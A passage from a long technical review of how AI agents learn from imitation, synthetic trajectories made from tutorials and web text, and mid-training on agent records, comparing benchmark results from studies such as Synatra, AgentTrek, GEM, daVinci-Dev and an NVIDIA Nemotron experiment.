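J is the average total reward, π* is the expert's policy and π̂ is the learner's. R is the most reward that one attempt can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear in the formula.

The dependence on record length drops out partly because the learner is trained to minimise the logarithmic loss, the standard loss in next-token prediction. Over a whole record, this loss limits the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point, and a departure can lower the total score by at most R. If the score is whether the tests pass at the end, R is 1 for a repair of ten commands and for one of a thousand. Longer records also contain more decisions to learn from. If the same policy applies throughout, the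 learner's error rate per step, ε, should fall as records get longer, so it would be wrong to hold ε at 0.01 while increasing the number of steps, T, from 100 to 1,000.

The independence from length holds under several conditions:

- The total reward must not grow with the length of the task. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R equals T, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T. That is still much better than T², and similar to DAgger.
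- The set of possible policies must not become more complex as tasks get longer. A learner that needed a separate rule for every step would lose the benefit of longer records.
- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, using only the information available to the learner.

Experts who vary their behaviour are harder to learn from, because the main part of the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes about four times as many. Developers vary, since two may fix the same bug differently. For consistent experts, Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert for advice during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on cloning in general without further assumptions about the policies. Their experiments with control tasks and text generation support the theory.

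This is encouraging for training on logs of software work, where a single test result often determines the reward and the same model chooses every command. It does not help the player in the box game, because the expert's policy depends on a location that the learner cannot see. The driving example is less clear. The dashboard light comes on only after the driver starts to brake, so a network that relies on it should mispredict the first moment of every stop. With enough recordings and thorough enough training, cloning could in principle learn from those moments, but they are such a small share of the video that a network can get them wrong and still have a low average error.

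### One stuck agent, several explanations

*Agentic Critical Training* reports that, on ALFWorld, a model trained by imitation repeated the same failed action until the episode ended. Self-delusion could produce this behaviour if the model treated each of its attempts as evidence that the action was right, as with the slot machine. Causal confusion could produce it if the model had learned that experts tend to repeat their previous action. Or the expert's records may never have shown that action failing, so the model had no example of what to do next.

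These explanations can be tested in different ways. If the cause is causal confusion, hiding the previous action from the model should help. If the expert records lacked failures and recoveries, adding records that include them should help. If the experts acted on something the model can't observe, more of their records would not fix the problem, but practice would. The paper's fully trained model worked out what was wrong and changed its action, so training can correct the behaviour, but this result doesn't show which explanation was right.

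### Which failures come from prose and which from logs

Self-delusion can come from both prose and logs. When a developer writes in a blog post that the page-count function caused a bug, the claim is usually correct, because the developer checked before writing it. A language model can write the same sentence as a guess and then continue as if someone had checked. Ortega and colleagues warn that the problem can get worse if the model's text goes back into its training data, because the model then learns from its own guesses as though they were evidence about the world.

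Causal confusion like that in the dashboard example occurs mainly with logs, because it requires a record of side effects alongside the actions, and more detailed logs capture more side effects. Prose is often less prone to it. A driver describing a near miss would write about the pedestrian and probably wouldn't mention the dashboard light. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, short explanations helped the network in a similar way by identifying which of several matching features mattered. But prose has its own shortcuts, and people sometimes give the wrong reason for what they did.

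Errors can compound in any model that continues from its own output, whether it is writing an essay or repairing software. But the calculations by Ross and Bagnell and by Foster and colleagues require records of an expert's actions. They don't apply to an agent that learned to act from prose alone, because there are no expert actions to measure its error rate against. Prose may even help an agent recover from mistakes. Skilled developers rarely make some of the mistakes that troubleshooting guides describe, so their logs contain few examples of how to fix them.

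### Putting demonstrations and practice in one stream

Since other people's records can teach a model a great deal but cannot always show what its own actions will cause, some researchers want to combine the two. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, describes an ideal agent that learns from a single sequence of symbols. The agent and the world take turns writing to it, and a rule determines whose turn it is. The agent considers every possible computable explanation p of the sequence and gives more weight to those that predict the world's responses:

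w(p | history) ∝ w(p) · ∏ₖ νₚ(oₖ | earlier history, aₖ)

Here w(p) is the explanation's starting weight, which is higher for shorter explanations, and νₚ is the probability the explanation assigns to the world's response oₖ after the agent's action aₖ. The product leaves out the probabilities of the agent's own actions, which prevents self-delusion. Someone else's demonstration does count as evidence, because it is part of the world's responses.

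Ortega proves that such an agent can learn to imitate any computable pattern of behaviour if it sometimes sees the right continuation and sometimes has to supply it. When each situation always has the same right answer, the expected number of mistakes is finite, even over an endless sequence. No real computer can consider every explanation, and a finite number of mistakes may still be enormous. But the proof supports the idea that an agent can learn from demonstrations and from acting in the same stream, as long as it keeps its own actions separate from the evidence.

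Nando de Freitas, who worked on both *Shaking the foundations* and Gato, proposed in a June 2026 post that models should train on a single continual, causal stream. To prevent the failures described here, the stream would need to contain the model's own choices and their results, not just data in chronological order. The expert's records in the box game are already in order, with each choice before its result, and they still mislead the model. Adding the model's own choices would bring in boxes with frogs in them, drives in which no light came on before the brake, and the situations that the model's own errors create. Collecting such data requires environments where the model can safely make those errors, and a model that learns from it continually has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton and Javed are trying to solve.

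## Turning written procedures into interaction records

Environments where a model can safely make mistakes are expensive to build. The web already has a vast number of written procedures, from troubleshooting guides to instructions for reclaiming hospital costs, and many describe both actions and their results. If these texts contain most of what an agent needs but in the wrong form, converting them into interaction records could replace a good deal of recording and practice.

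*Synatra* (Ou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a direct demonstration as a pair (sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ contains the goal, the earlier actions and the current screen, and aₜ is the correct next action. The conversion has to add these pairs. An article about cancelling a PayPal payment, for example, tells the reader to log in but doesn't show the login page or list the several clicks and keystrokes that logging in takes. The developer's blog post about the page count has similar gaps.

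### Tutorials as web demonstrations

Ou and colleagues had a language model fill these gaps with invented details. They started with 25,000 wikiHow articles about using a computer or phone. The model turned each article into a specific scenario with exact clicks and keystrokes, then wrote the HTML for a page that could appear between two of the steps. The page had to show the results of the earlier steps and contain the button or field needed for the next one. These examples had reliable procedures but invented pages. For a second batch, the model received real web pages and invented tasks and actions for them. A mixture of the two kinds worked better than either alone when each comparison used 9,000 examples.

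After fine-tuning on about 100,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0% to 6.28% on WebArena, which tests longer tasks on working websites. Some of what the model learned was very basic, and almost any well-formed set of demonstrations might have taught it. Before training, about 95% of its actions referred to page elements that did not exist, compared with 0.7% afterwards.

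The researchers also compared their synthetic data with human demonstrations. They split about 1,000 recorded tasks from the Mind2Web dataset into 9,000 single steps, then trained one copy of the model on those and another on 9,000 synthetic steps. On MiniWoB++, a set of short tasks on simplified pages, the human data raised the success rate by 3.96 points and the synthetic data raised it by 17.81. On WebArena, the human data produced no gain, while the synthetic data raised the success rate by 4.56 points.

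This doesn't mean a language model demonstrates web tasks better than people do. The human recordings contained no tasks that ask for an answer in words and no examples of when to stop. Adding synthetic examples of both did not close the gap, and Ou and colleagues suspect that variety matters more. To record someone returning an order, for instance, a researcher needs an account with an order to return, whereas a model can make one up. They also put the cost of a synthetic demonstration at about 3% of a human one, but this seems to compare one synthetic step ($0.031) with a whole human recording ($0.80). Their figures imply that a synthetic step costs about a third as much as a human one.

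*AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used real web pages instead of the invented ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed tutorials on live websites while software recorded the screens, its reasoning and its actions, and a second copy of GPT-4o judged whether each attempt had worked. Of 23,430 tutorials, 10,398 led to a successful record, at a cost of $0.55 each. In a separate test on 400 tasks, the agent succeeded 208 times with a tutorial and 63 times with only the goal. The tutorials gave the agent information it lacked, though part of that was just the address of the right page.

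That result seems to conflict with a finding by Ou and colleagues. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model the three most relevant tutorials for each WebArena task and saw only a marginal improvement. They concluded that models struggle to use such knowledge until it is converted into trajectories. GPT-4o could use tutorials without that conversion, but it was a stronger model and each of its tutorials described the exact task it was attempting, so conversion may matter mostly for weak models or loosely matching texts. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found that agents with a tutorial did no better when a language model also predicted the outcome of each possible action in words, which it attributes to hallucinations in the predictions. The agents used those predictions while acting, so the finding doesn't rule out that invented pages are useful in training,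 but it is a reason to distrust them.

Xu, Lu and colleagues also trained a model that works from screenshots and tested it on Mind2Web tasks from unfamiliar domains. It chose the right step 42.1% of the time after training on the AgentTrek records (45.0% according to a chart in the same paper), 47.7% after training on human records and 52.6% after training on both. There were about ten times as many AgentTrek records as human records, but the human records had the advantage of coming from the benchmark's own training set.

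More recent work also draws on video. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes 45,049 trajectories made from 16,974 tutorial videos, covering more than 5,600 applications. Videos show the real screen, so there is no need to invent one.

### Tool use from ordinary web text

*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach from tutorials to ordinary web text, and from clicking to calling tools. Its method, GEM, has four stages followed by a check.

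The first stage keeps only text that describes multi-step procedures involving an app, a website, a computer or another machine. In a sample of about 250,000 segments from a large web corpus, around 14% met this criterion. The discarded text presumably includes a lot about what people want and believe, the material that matters most in Andreas's argument.

In the second stage, a model lists the steps of each procedure, notes constraints such as which step must come first, and designs a tool for every step. One of the paper's source texts explains how to measure for photo frames and which sizes are possible. From this text, the model designed tools to identify a customer, calculate the size of a frame, check it against the limits and place an order. The tools are descriptions with no software behind them.

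In the third stage, GLM-4.6, which also made the real runs for *daVinci-Dev*, writes the trajectory as a whole conversation in one pass. The conversation includes the rules the assistant must follow, the customer's requests, the assistant's replies and tool calls, and the tools' outputs. The model is instructed to include at least three kinds of difficulty, such as an error to recover from or a request that breaks the rules.

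These first drafts tend to be too easy, so in the fourth stage a model rewrites them with more tools, vaguer requests and traps. This raises the average number of messages from 30 to 46 and tool calls from 8 to 16. A program then checks that every call matches a tool's definition, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, rejects conversations in which the assistant makes up a value or contradicts something said earlier.

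The photo-frame conversation shows how an error can go unnoticed. The customer wants a 50 × 70 cm photo framed behind non-glare glass with a 3 cm border, and the size-checking tool rejects the resulting 56 × 76 cm frame as too big. The assistant explains that the limit is 60 × 70 cm, then recommends a 2 cm border, which makes the frame 54 × 74 cm, still 4 cm too tall. The customer agrees, and according to the paper the order goes through. Working software that applied the stated limit would have rejected it again. When one model writes both sides of the exchange, it makes the tool outputs fit the story.

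Even so, the records work well as training data. Xu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 10,000 of them and tested the results on the multi-turn part of BFCL V3, in which agents call functions in a Python environment over several turns. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.35% to 44.88%, above GPT-4.1's 38.88%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 18.00% to 30.25%. Training the larger model on 50,000 examples from TOUCAN, a set of conversations collected from real tool servers, raised its score only to 35.00%. But TOUCAN's conversations average about 6 turns, so the gap may be due more to their length than to whether the tool outputs were real.

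A second benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Two rival datasets, APIGen-MT and Simia, come from an earlier version of the same airline and shop environments, so models trained on them have practised in the right domain. GEM's data comes from unrelated web text. The scores are average success rates over four attempts at each task:

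| Training data | Airline, 8B | Airline, 32B | Retail, 8B | Retail, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3 | 13.00 | 21.00 | 38.16 | 43.20 |
| APIGen-MT (same domains) | 23.50 | 36.00 | 42.54 | 44.52 |
| Simia (same domains) | 35.50 | 38.00 | 43.20 | 48.03 |
| GEM (web text) | 22.00 | 35.50 | 44.52 | 55.48 |

For the airline, practice in the right domain still works best, by a wide margin for the smaller model. In retail, GEM does better than both alternatives, and its lead is widest with the larger model. The difference might arise because shopping is a common subject on the web, while rules for changing plane tickets are more specialised, but the paper does not test this.

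### What the teacher model contributes

Xu, Li and colleagues credit the gains to human problem-solving experience stored in the text. But the text supplied only the outline. GLM-4.6, already a capable agent, generated the exact actions, the reasoning and the assistant's recoveries from errors, so some of its ability very likely reached the student. The improvement could therefore be ordinary distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's outputs, with the web text mainly adding variety in topics.

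Results without the rewriting stage give some indication of how much the source text contributes, because rewriting adds material that the text does not contain. Without rewriting, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.50% on BFCL, making only a quarter of the gain it made with rewriting. Its retail score on τ²-bench, 40.35%, was below that of the untrained model. The 8-billion-parameter model made about two-thirds of its BFCL gain without rewriting. These results do not isolate the text's effect, since GLM-4.6 also wrote the first drafts. But for the larger model at least, most of the benefit came from rewriting.

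The researchers' own instructions are another possible source. The rewriting prompt specifies requests with missing details, requests that no available tool can meet, and important facts buried in long outputs. BFCL's three harder categories test similar situations, namely missing parameters, missing functions and long contexts. A model trained on these situations should do well in those categories, regardless of which text the conversations were based on.

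Xu, Li and colleagues trained a smaller model to do the conversion without GLM-4.6. When trained on the smaller model's conversations, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 28.38% on BFCL with the original web corpus as the source and 28.50% with wikiHow. This made the conversations cheaper to generate, but they still depended indirectly on GLM-4.6, because the converter had learned from 10,000 of its conversations.

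To separate the teacher's contribution from that of the texts, researchers could train four copies of one student, each on a different set of records, with the number and length of records held equal. GLM-4.6 would write two of the sets, and a model of similar general ability but without agent training would write the other two. Each teacher would write one set from procedural texts and one from bare topics such as "ordering a picture frame", with the same instructions throughout. If GLM-4.6's records were just as useful without the texts, the texts would have added little. If the other teacher's text-based records brought most of the gain, and its topic-only records did not, the information must have come largely from the texts. The second teacher would be hard to find, because developers now mix agent records into the training of most capable models.

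*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) changes the teacher and keeps everything else the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B wrote the tool-use dataset first, Qwen3-32B then wrote it again, and reinforcement learning in working environments followed. Most results hardly changed, though a 4-billion-parameter student scored 6.4 points lower on BFCL's multi-turn tasks with the Qwen teacher. This suggests that the choice between two competent teachers often matters little. Both teachers could already use tools, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with one that couldn't.

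AgentTrek comes closer to isolating the effect of the text, since the same agent attempted the same kind of task with and without a tutorial. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the AgentTrek records may also have outperformed GPT-4o, which produced them. The Qwen model scored 22.40% on WebArena, while GPT-4o scored 13.10% in an earlier evaluation. This can happen if the tutorials help the model producing the records succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail, and if only the successes are used for training. But the paper gives no score for the Qwen model before it was trained on the records, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

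### Adding tools that run

The Chinese company Meituan, where several of GEM's creators work, used the same approach in a much larger model. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model whose mid-training included agent records from two sources. One source was text, which supplied variety. The developers turned text into records by following GEM's steps, but they also changed some of the records. In some, they hid details that a tool needed, so that the assistant had to look them up first. In others, they added several alternative actions at a step, with reasoning for choosing among them.

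The second source was small Python programs that implemented each tool. For each set of tools, the developers drew a graph showing which tools need information from which others. They picked a valid chain of calls from the graph, wrote a task that the chain would solve, ran the code and checked that the database ended in the right state. A program like this for the frame shop would have compared 74 cm with the limit and refused the order.

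The report compares the new mid-training recipe with the old one on τ²-bench, using pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a task that the model solves only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of being solved at least once in 16 attempts. The measure suits a model that is about to start reinforcement learning, because rewards can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. The new recipe gave higher pass@k. But it added the text-based records, the executable ones and some extra planning data together, so the comparison can't show whether text alone would have been enough. The finished model's 88.2% on τ²-bench also reflects reinforcement learning across more than 10,000 environments.

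*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original documents in its training mixture. Of its 20.3 billion tokens, 10.8 billion are web pages, PDFs and code, 7.7 billion are exercises and trajectories that a large Qwen model derived from those documents, and 1.8 billion are trajectories, many written by versions of GPT-5, based mainly on real tool interfaces. Mid-training on this mixture improved two small models on three tool-use benchmarks compared with fine-tuning alone, and the improvement usually remained after reinforcement learning. The teacher problem applies here too, and the teachers are even stronger.

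### Pull requests and real runs

Records of software work can rely less on what a teacher model makes up, because a finished code change fixes the outcome. In *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), a language model invents both the tool calls and their results, which may be wrong, but each record must end in a real repository.

*daVinci-Dev* goes further by leaving most of the human material unchanged. Its larger corpus, the 68.6 billion tokens of rearranged pull requests, combines 26.7 billion from the 10,000 most popular GitHub repositories with 41.9 billion from Python projects. People wrote the bug reports and the code, and a language model added only a short summary of each pull request and clearer descriptions of some commits. The smaller corpus contains GLM-4.6's real runs, with 0.7 billion tokens from attempts that passed all the tests and 2.4 billion from attempts that failed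 some. The team used the passing runs three times in mid-training, which brought the smaller corpus to about 4.5 billion tokens.

The team trained two Qwen2.5 models on different combinations and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. After mid-training, the team fine-tuned most versions on one of two sets of agent trajectories. The weaker set was SWE-smith, a public collection of 0.11 billion tokens generated mostly by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stronger set was the 0.7 billion tokens of passing runs.

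| Mid-training data | Tokens (billions) | Fine-tuning | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | SWE-smith | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| All pull requests | 68.6 | SWE-smith | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| None | 0 | Passing runs | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | 41.9 | Passing runs | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| All pull requests | 68.6 | Passing runs | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Python pull requests and real runs | 46.4 | Passing runs | 53.6% | 57.8% |
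| All pull requests and real runs | 73.1 | Passing runs | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Real runs | 4.5 | None | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Python pull requests and real runs | 46.4 | None | 49.9% | 54.8% |

How much the pull requests help depends on the fine-tuning data that follows them. They added 8.4 points to the larger model when it was fine-tuned on the weaker set, SWE-smith, but only 1.6 points with the stronger set, the passing runs. With the stronger set, the Python pull requests alone added nothing. Switching from SWE-smith to the passing runs, without any mid-training, added 18.6 points. The real runs therefore raised the score more than a corpus of rearranged pull requests about a hundred times larger, although they also differ from SWE-smith in size and in the model that made them.

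Among the models without fine-tuning, adding Python pull requests to the real runs raised the scores by 6.2 and 7.7 points. The team's explanation is that the runs teach a model how to interact with a repository, while the pull requests supply knowledge and a wider range of code changes. The models could work as agents straight after mid-training only if it had included real runs, so arranging pull requests to look like an agent's work was apparently not enough to teach them to do so.

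How the text is arranged may still matter. The earlier project Kimi-Dev split pull requests into separate exercises for finding the right files and for editing them. It scored about 46.0% with the larger model and the weaker fine-tuning set, after roughly 150 billion tokens of mid-training. *daVinci-Dev*, which kept the files and the edits together in one record, reached 46.4% with less than half as many tokens.

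The paper concludes that the scale and diversity of the pull requests are the dominant factors in its results. The scores with strong fine-tuning hardly support this. For the 72-billion-parameter model, all the mid-training data together added 1.9 points. The real runs accounted for only 0.3 of those points, which is one or two tasks on a 500-task benchmark. The experiments also don't test mid-training on the real runs alone followed by the same fine-tuning, which would be a useful comparison.

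This comparison is also hard to interpret because people made the edits in the pull requests, while a teacher model, GLM-4.6, generated the runs. The advantage of the runs could come from real test results or from a strong model's habits. Singhal and colleagues used a more controlled approach, keeping the natural software data the same and adding or removing agent traces.

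## How much real agent records add to text

The October 2026 study by Singhal and colleagues is probably the closest thing to a controlled test of what agent records add to text. They mid-trained one copy of the NVIDIA base model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 100 billion tokens from a mixture that included trajectories. A second copy had the same amount of mid-training without the trajectories, and a third had no mid-training. All three then received the same fine-tuning.

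Trajectories make up 10% of the full mixture. Most of the rest is natural software data, such as pull requests, repositories and histories of code changes (3%). The trajectories record over a million attempts by other models at programming, command-line work and web search, with about 30 million tool calls. They come from more than ten harnesses, including OpenHands, Codex and Claude Code. The model learned to predict only the agent's turns, because also predicting tool outputs gave worse results in a separate test.

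All three copies were fine-tuned on about 430,000 trajectories before the tests, mostly generated by the model GLM-5.2. The comparison therefore measures what about 10 billion tokens of trajectories add when a model trains on them earlier, alongside text. The scores below are the percentages of tasks solved in a single attempt after 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning. SWE-bench Multilingual extends SWE-bench to more programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

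| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the natural data alone added 0.8 points and the trajectories added another 3.0. Each row comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, so the natural data may have had no effect on this score. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the 6.6-point gap between the last two rows is about six tasks.

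The natural data looks more useful when each copy gets three attempts at a task. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at least once was 69.8% without mid-training, 72.6% with natural data and 73.2% with trajectories as well. The natural data may have let the model fix more kinds of bug, while the trajectories made it fix them more consistently. But the pattern may be chance, because the three-attempt score on SWE-bench Multilingual was 72.7% both with and without the natural data.

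### The same model in six harnesses

Changing the harness made a much larger difference. Singhal and colleagues ran the same three fine-tuned copies on SWE-bench Verified through six harnesses:

| Harness | No mid-training | Without trajectories | With trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
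| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Average | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

Without mid-training, the model solved 59.7% of the tasks through OpenHands but only 42.1% through Codex, though it had the same knowledge of software both times. The copy trained on trajectories scored almost as well with Codex as with OpenHands, so most of the 17.6-point gap must have come from how the model without mid-training handled Codex, rather than from Codex being a worse harness for these tasks. The natural data narrowed the gap by only 3 points.

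Memorising each harness's commands would explain some of this improvement. In an early snapshot of the trajectories, 19% came from Codex, where the gain was largest. But adding trajectories also raised the scores on Pi and Hermes, by 11.1 and 6.7 points, and neither appears in the snapshot's labels. Some of the records have generic or unknown labels, so the model may still have seen these harnesses in training. If it hadn't, it learned something about working through a harness that carries over to new ones. Singhal and colleagues didn't train a copy on trajectories from a single harness, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on the variety of harnesses.

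*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a large open model for command-line work, gives an example of a model's unfamiliarity with its tools. The model's mid-training included trajectories from more than a million runnable tasks, yet it made 35 tool-call errors in one long task by using the wrong names for tools and parameters. An agent built on the model traced the problem to training data dominated by one way of writing tool calls. Such errors can make an agent fail a repair that it understands.

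### What the natural data taught

Although the trajectories gave most of the gain, Singhal and colleagues keep natural data as the large majority of the mixture. They cite evidence that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, and a mixture of mostly trajectories would amount to much longer fine-tuning. They did not test such a mixture. They also note that SWE-bench scores can miss some abilities, such as following how a file changes.

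They measured this ability with LoCoDiff, a test in which the model reads the full history of changes to a file and must write the final version. For example, if a developer adds one to a page count, undoes that edit and then rounds the division up, the model's version should include only the rounding. One Lightning model trained for 10 billion tokens without histories of code changes reproduced 1.3% of the files exactly. When half of the 10 billion tokens came from such histories, the figure was 29.8%.

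The training data came from people's commits and pull requests. Some documents gave the first version of a file, every change in order and the final version, so they recorded actions and their effects even though no agent was involved. A model can clearly learn from such documents to follow the effects of someone else's edits. It is less certain that this makes the model a better agent, because scores on LoCoDiff, which tests this skill, did not reliably predict results after fine-tuning.

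Text may still contribute a lot to agency, even though natural data produced only a small gain. The base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and the repositories in the new mixture came from an NVIDIA pretraining corpus. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding more text and of adding trajectories, which were almost absent from the model's earlier training. A model trained on trajectories without any pretraining on text would probably do far worse, but the study didn't include one.

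Singhal and colleagues also didn't compare mid-training with using the same tokens for longer pretraining or fine-tuning. An extra 10 billion tokens of trajectories during fine-tuning might have worked just as well. They tested only Nemotron models, mainly on programming. Because other models produced the trajectories, some of the gain may be ordinary distillation, as with the records that GLM-4.6 wrote from web text.

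The recipe continued to help in longer runs. After 500 billion tokens, a version of Lightning already adapted to long contexts rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 55.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Almost all of the Verified gain came in the first 100 billion tokens, while the Multilingual score kept rising. The larger Nemotron 3.5 Super improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, after 280 billion tokens. These runs were not repeated without trajectories, so they show only the effect of the whole mixture.

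### Removing a whole stage

Other teams have tested the effect of agent training, but usually by leaving out the entire training stage. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a Tencent model with just under 2 billion parameters. Its last training stage before fine-tuning used 340 billion tokens, about 60% of them from trajectories. With the same later training, adding this stage raised the model's score from 12.4% to 17.7% on SWE-bench Verified, from 31.1% to 33.9% on GAIA, a test of research questions, and from 12.5% to 15.0% on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Its score on the function-calling benchmark BFCL V3 fell from 59.3% to 58.0%.

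These results are weaker evidence about trajectories than NVIDIA's, because the version without the stage trained on 340 billion fewer tokens. The team also uses the word "trajectory" broadly. Its 200-billion-token collection includes 20 billion tokens of mathematics with no outside environment, and 25 billion in which a language model rewrote ordinary reasoning into labelled phases such as planning, action and reflection.

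Smaller experiments in *Youtu-LLM* suggest that the programming trajectories taught the model much more about how to use its tools than about how to recognise a correct repair. Adding the trajectories raised the average score on questions about setting up software from 20.4% to 39.3%. On questions about fixing issues, models trained with them scored 58.1% for tool use, ahead of 47.7% for Qwen3-4B, which is twice the size. But all the models compared scored between 24% and 29% on finding the faulty code and recognising the right patch.

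Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a web research agent, AgentFounder, and tested whether its extra training data needed real tool outputs. They started with Qwen3-30B and two kinds of data. For the first kind, a language model turned collected facts into questions. Then, without running any searches, it either wrote a plan and a first tool call for each question or reasoned its way to an answer. One question combined facts about Paris, its museums and its air show to identify the airline Riyadh Air. A separate check by a language model raised the share of sound plans from 50% to 82%.

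The second kind was made from real trajectories, including failed ones. At each step, a language model wrote alternatives to the agent's action and shuffled them with the original. The text then showed the original action as the one chosen, followed by its real result. After the last step, it stated whether the attempt had succeeded.

Training on 50 billion tokens of the first kind, followed by fine-tuning, raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 26.9% to 31.4%. It also raised the score on BrowseComp's Chinese version from 29.8% to 37.0%, and on GAIA from 67.0% to 72.8%. A mixture of both kinds, again with about 50 billion tokens, left the BrowseComp score unchanged, raised the score on the Chinese version by 3.1 points and lowered the GAIA score by 2.9 points. The GAIA drop amounts to three questions, since the team used only 103.

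Most of the benefit at this scale therefore came from data made without running any tools. This counts against the idea that real tool outputs make agent records valuable, although the later fine-tuning did include real trajectories. It counts less against the idea that a model learns from how a stronger model plans, because a language model wrote the plans. The full AgentFounder run used about 300 billion tokens and raised the average score on four benchmarks by about 6 points with each of three fine-tuning sets.

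### When trajectories are scarce

An earlier experiment suggests that skills learned outside full agent runs are far more useful than NVIDIA's experiment suggests. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first mid-trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on their separate repair exercises, which also covered writing tests. The model then learned from worked examples of reasoning and practised code edits with rewards. The team fine-tuned it on trajectories only after these stages, in amounts ranging from 100 to 5,016.

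With 100 trajectories (about 8 million tokens), this model matched the original base model's best score with all 5,016 (about 400 million tokens). With all 5,016 trajectories, it solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Without any trajectories, a copy that had only the mid-training did worse than the fully trained model, but it caught up after 200. Once a model has the component skills, it may need only a few hundred trajectories to start using them in a particular harness.

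Yang and colleagues also examined when successful repairs happened. A language model marked the point in each attempt where the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet rerun the tests. Over three runs of the benchmark, the agent built on the original base model had a working fix at that point 484 times, and the agent built on the fully trained model 605 times. By the end of the attempts, the two agents had gained another 94 and 113 successes, respectively. So 121 of the second agent's 140 extra successes were in place before it reran the tests. Most of its advantage came from understanding the bug or writing the code, and much less from responding to test results.

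This conflicts with NVIDIA's finding less than it appears to, because even NVIDIA's shorter fine-tuning used 33 billion tokens, about 80 times the largest amount in *Kimi-Dev*. With that many trajectories, a model can learn both the component skills and the way of working, so earlier training on text adds less. In *daVinci-Dev*, too, training on pull requests helped far more before weak fine-tuning than before strong fine-tuning.

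*Kimi-Dev* also doesn't isolate the effect of text. More than half of its mid-training tokens came from four passes over 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent interaction, and later training with rewards contributed too. The evidence therefore supports training on component skills more clearly than it supports training on ordinary pull requests.

### Practice with long contexts

Trajectories are also long. An agent may need a detail from a file it opened fifty steps ago, or have to remember which of three edits it later undid. Training on trajectories gives a model practice at using information from much earlier steps, which could improve its results even if it learned nothing from the agent's choices.

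In *AgentFounder*, cutting long records short reduced their value. With 50 billion training tokens in total, a model trained only on stretches of up to 32,000 tokens scored 31.4% on BrowseComp. Adding a second stage with stretches of up to 128,000 tokens, which kept long records whole, raised the score to 35.5%.

*TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly by turning trajectories into reading exercises. In one type, the model has to find a particular passage among similar ones. In another, it answers a question that depends on several files or search results, and in a third, it works out what a file contained after a series of edits. For the page-count repair, the third type might have the model give the contents of the function just before the developer undid the mistaken edit.

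All the mid-trained versions of Qwen3-14B trained on 30 billion tokens of general data and 10 billion tokens based on trajectories, then went through the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, the version with all three kinds of exercise scored 54.4%, the version with unaltered trajectories scored 53.6%, and fine-tuning alone gave 42.1%. The version with the exercises also did slightly better on the six other benchmarks in this comparison.

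The second type of exercise is the most informative because it presents files, documents and outputs from a trajectory as evidence for a question, without laying out the agent's actions in order. Used alone, it still gave a score of 52.1%. Trajectories from search tasks, which involve no bug fixing, gave 50.3%. Much of the improvement in software repair evidently doesn't depend on showing the model how an agent repairs software.

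These results don't show that the exercises caused the improvement, because Peng and colleagues did not train a version on the general data alone. That data, 30 billion tokens that included long stretches of code and repositories, could account for much of the 10 to 12 points by which these versions beat fine-tuning alone. The comparison with unaltered trajectories is fairer, and in it the exercises added only 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

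They also report a perfect rank correlation between gains on a test of finding details in long texts and gains on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. The correlation is based on four versions of the model, and two random rankings of four items match one time in 24.

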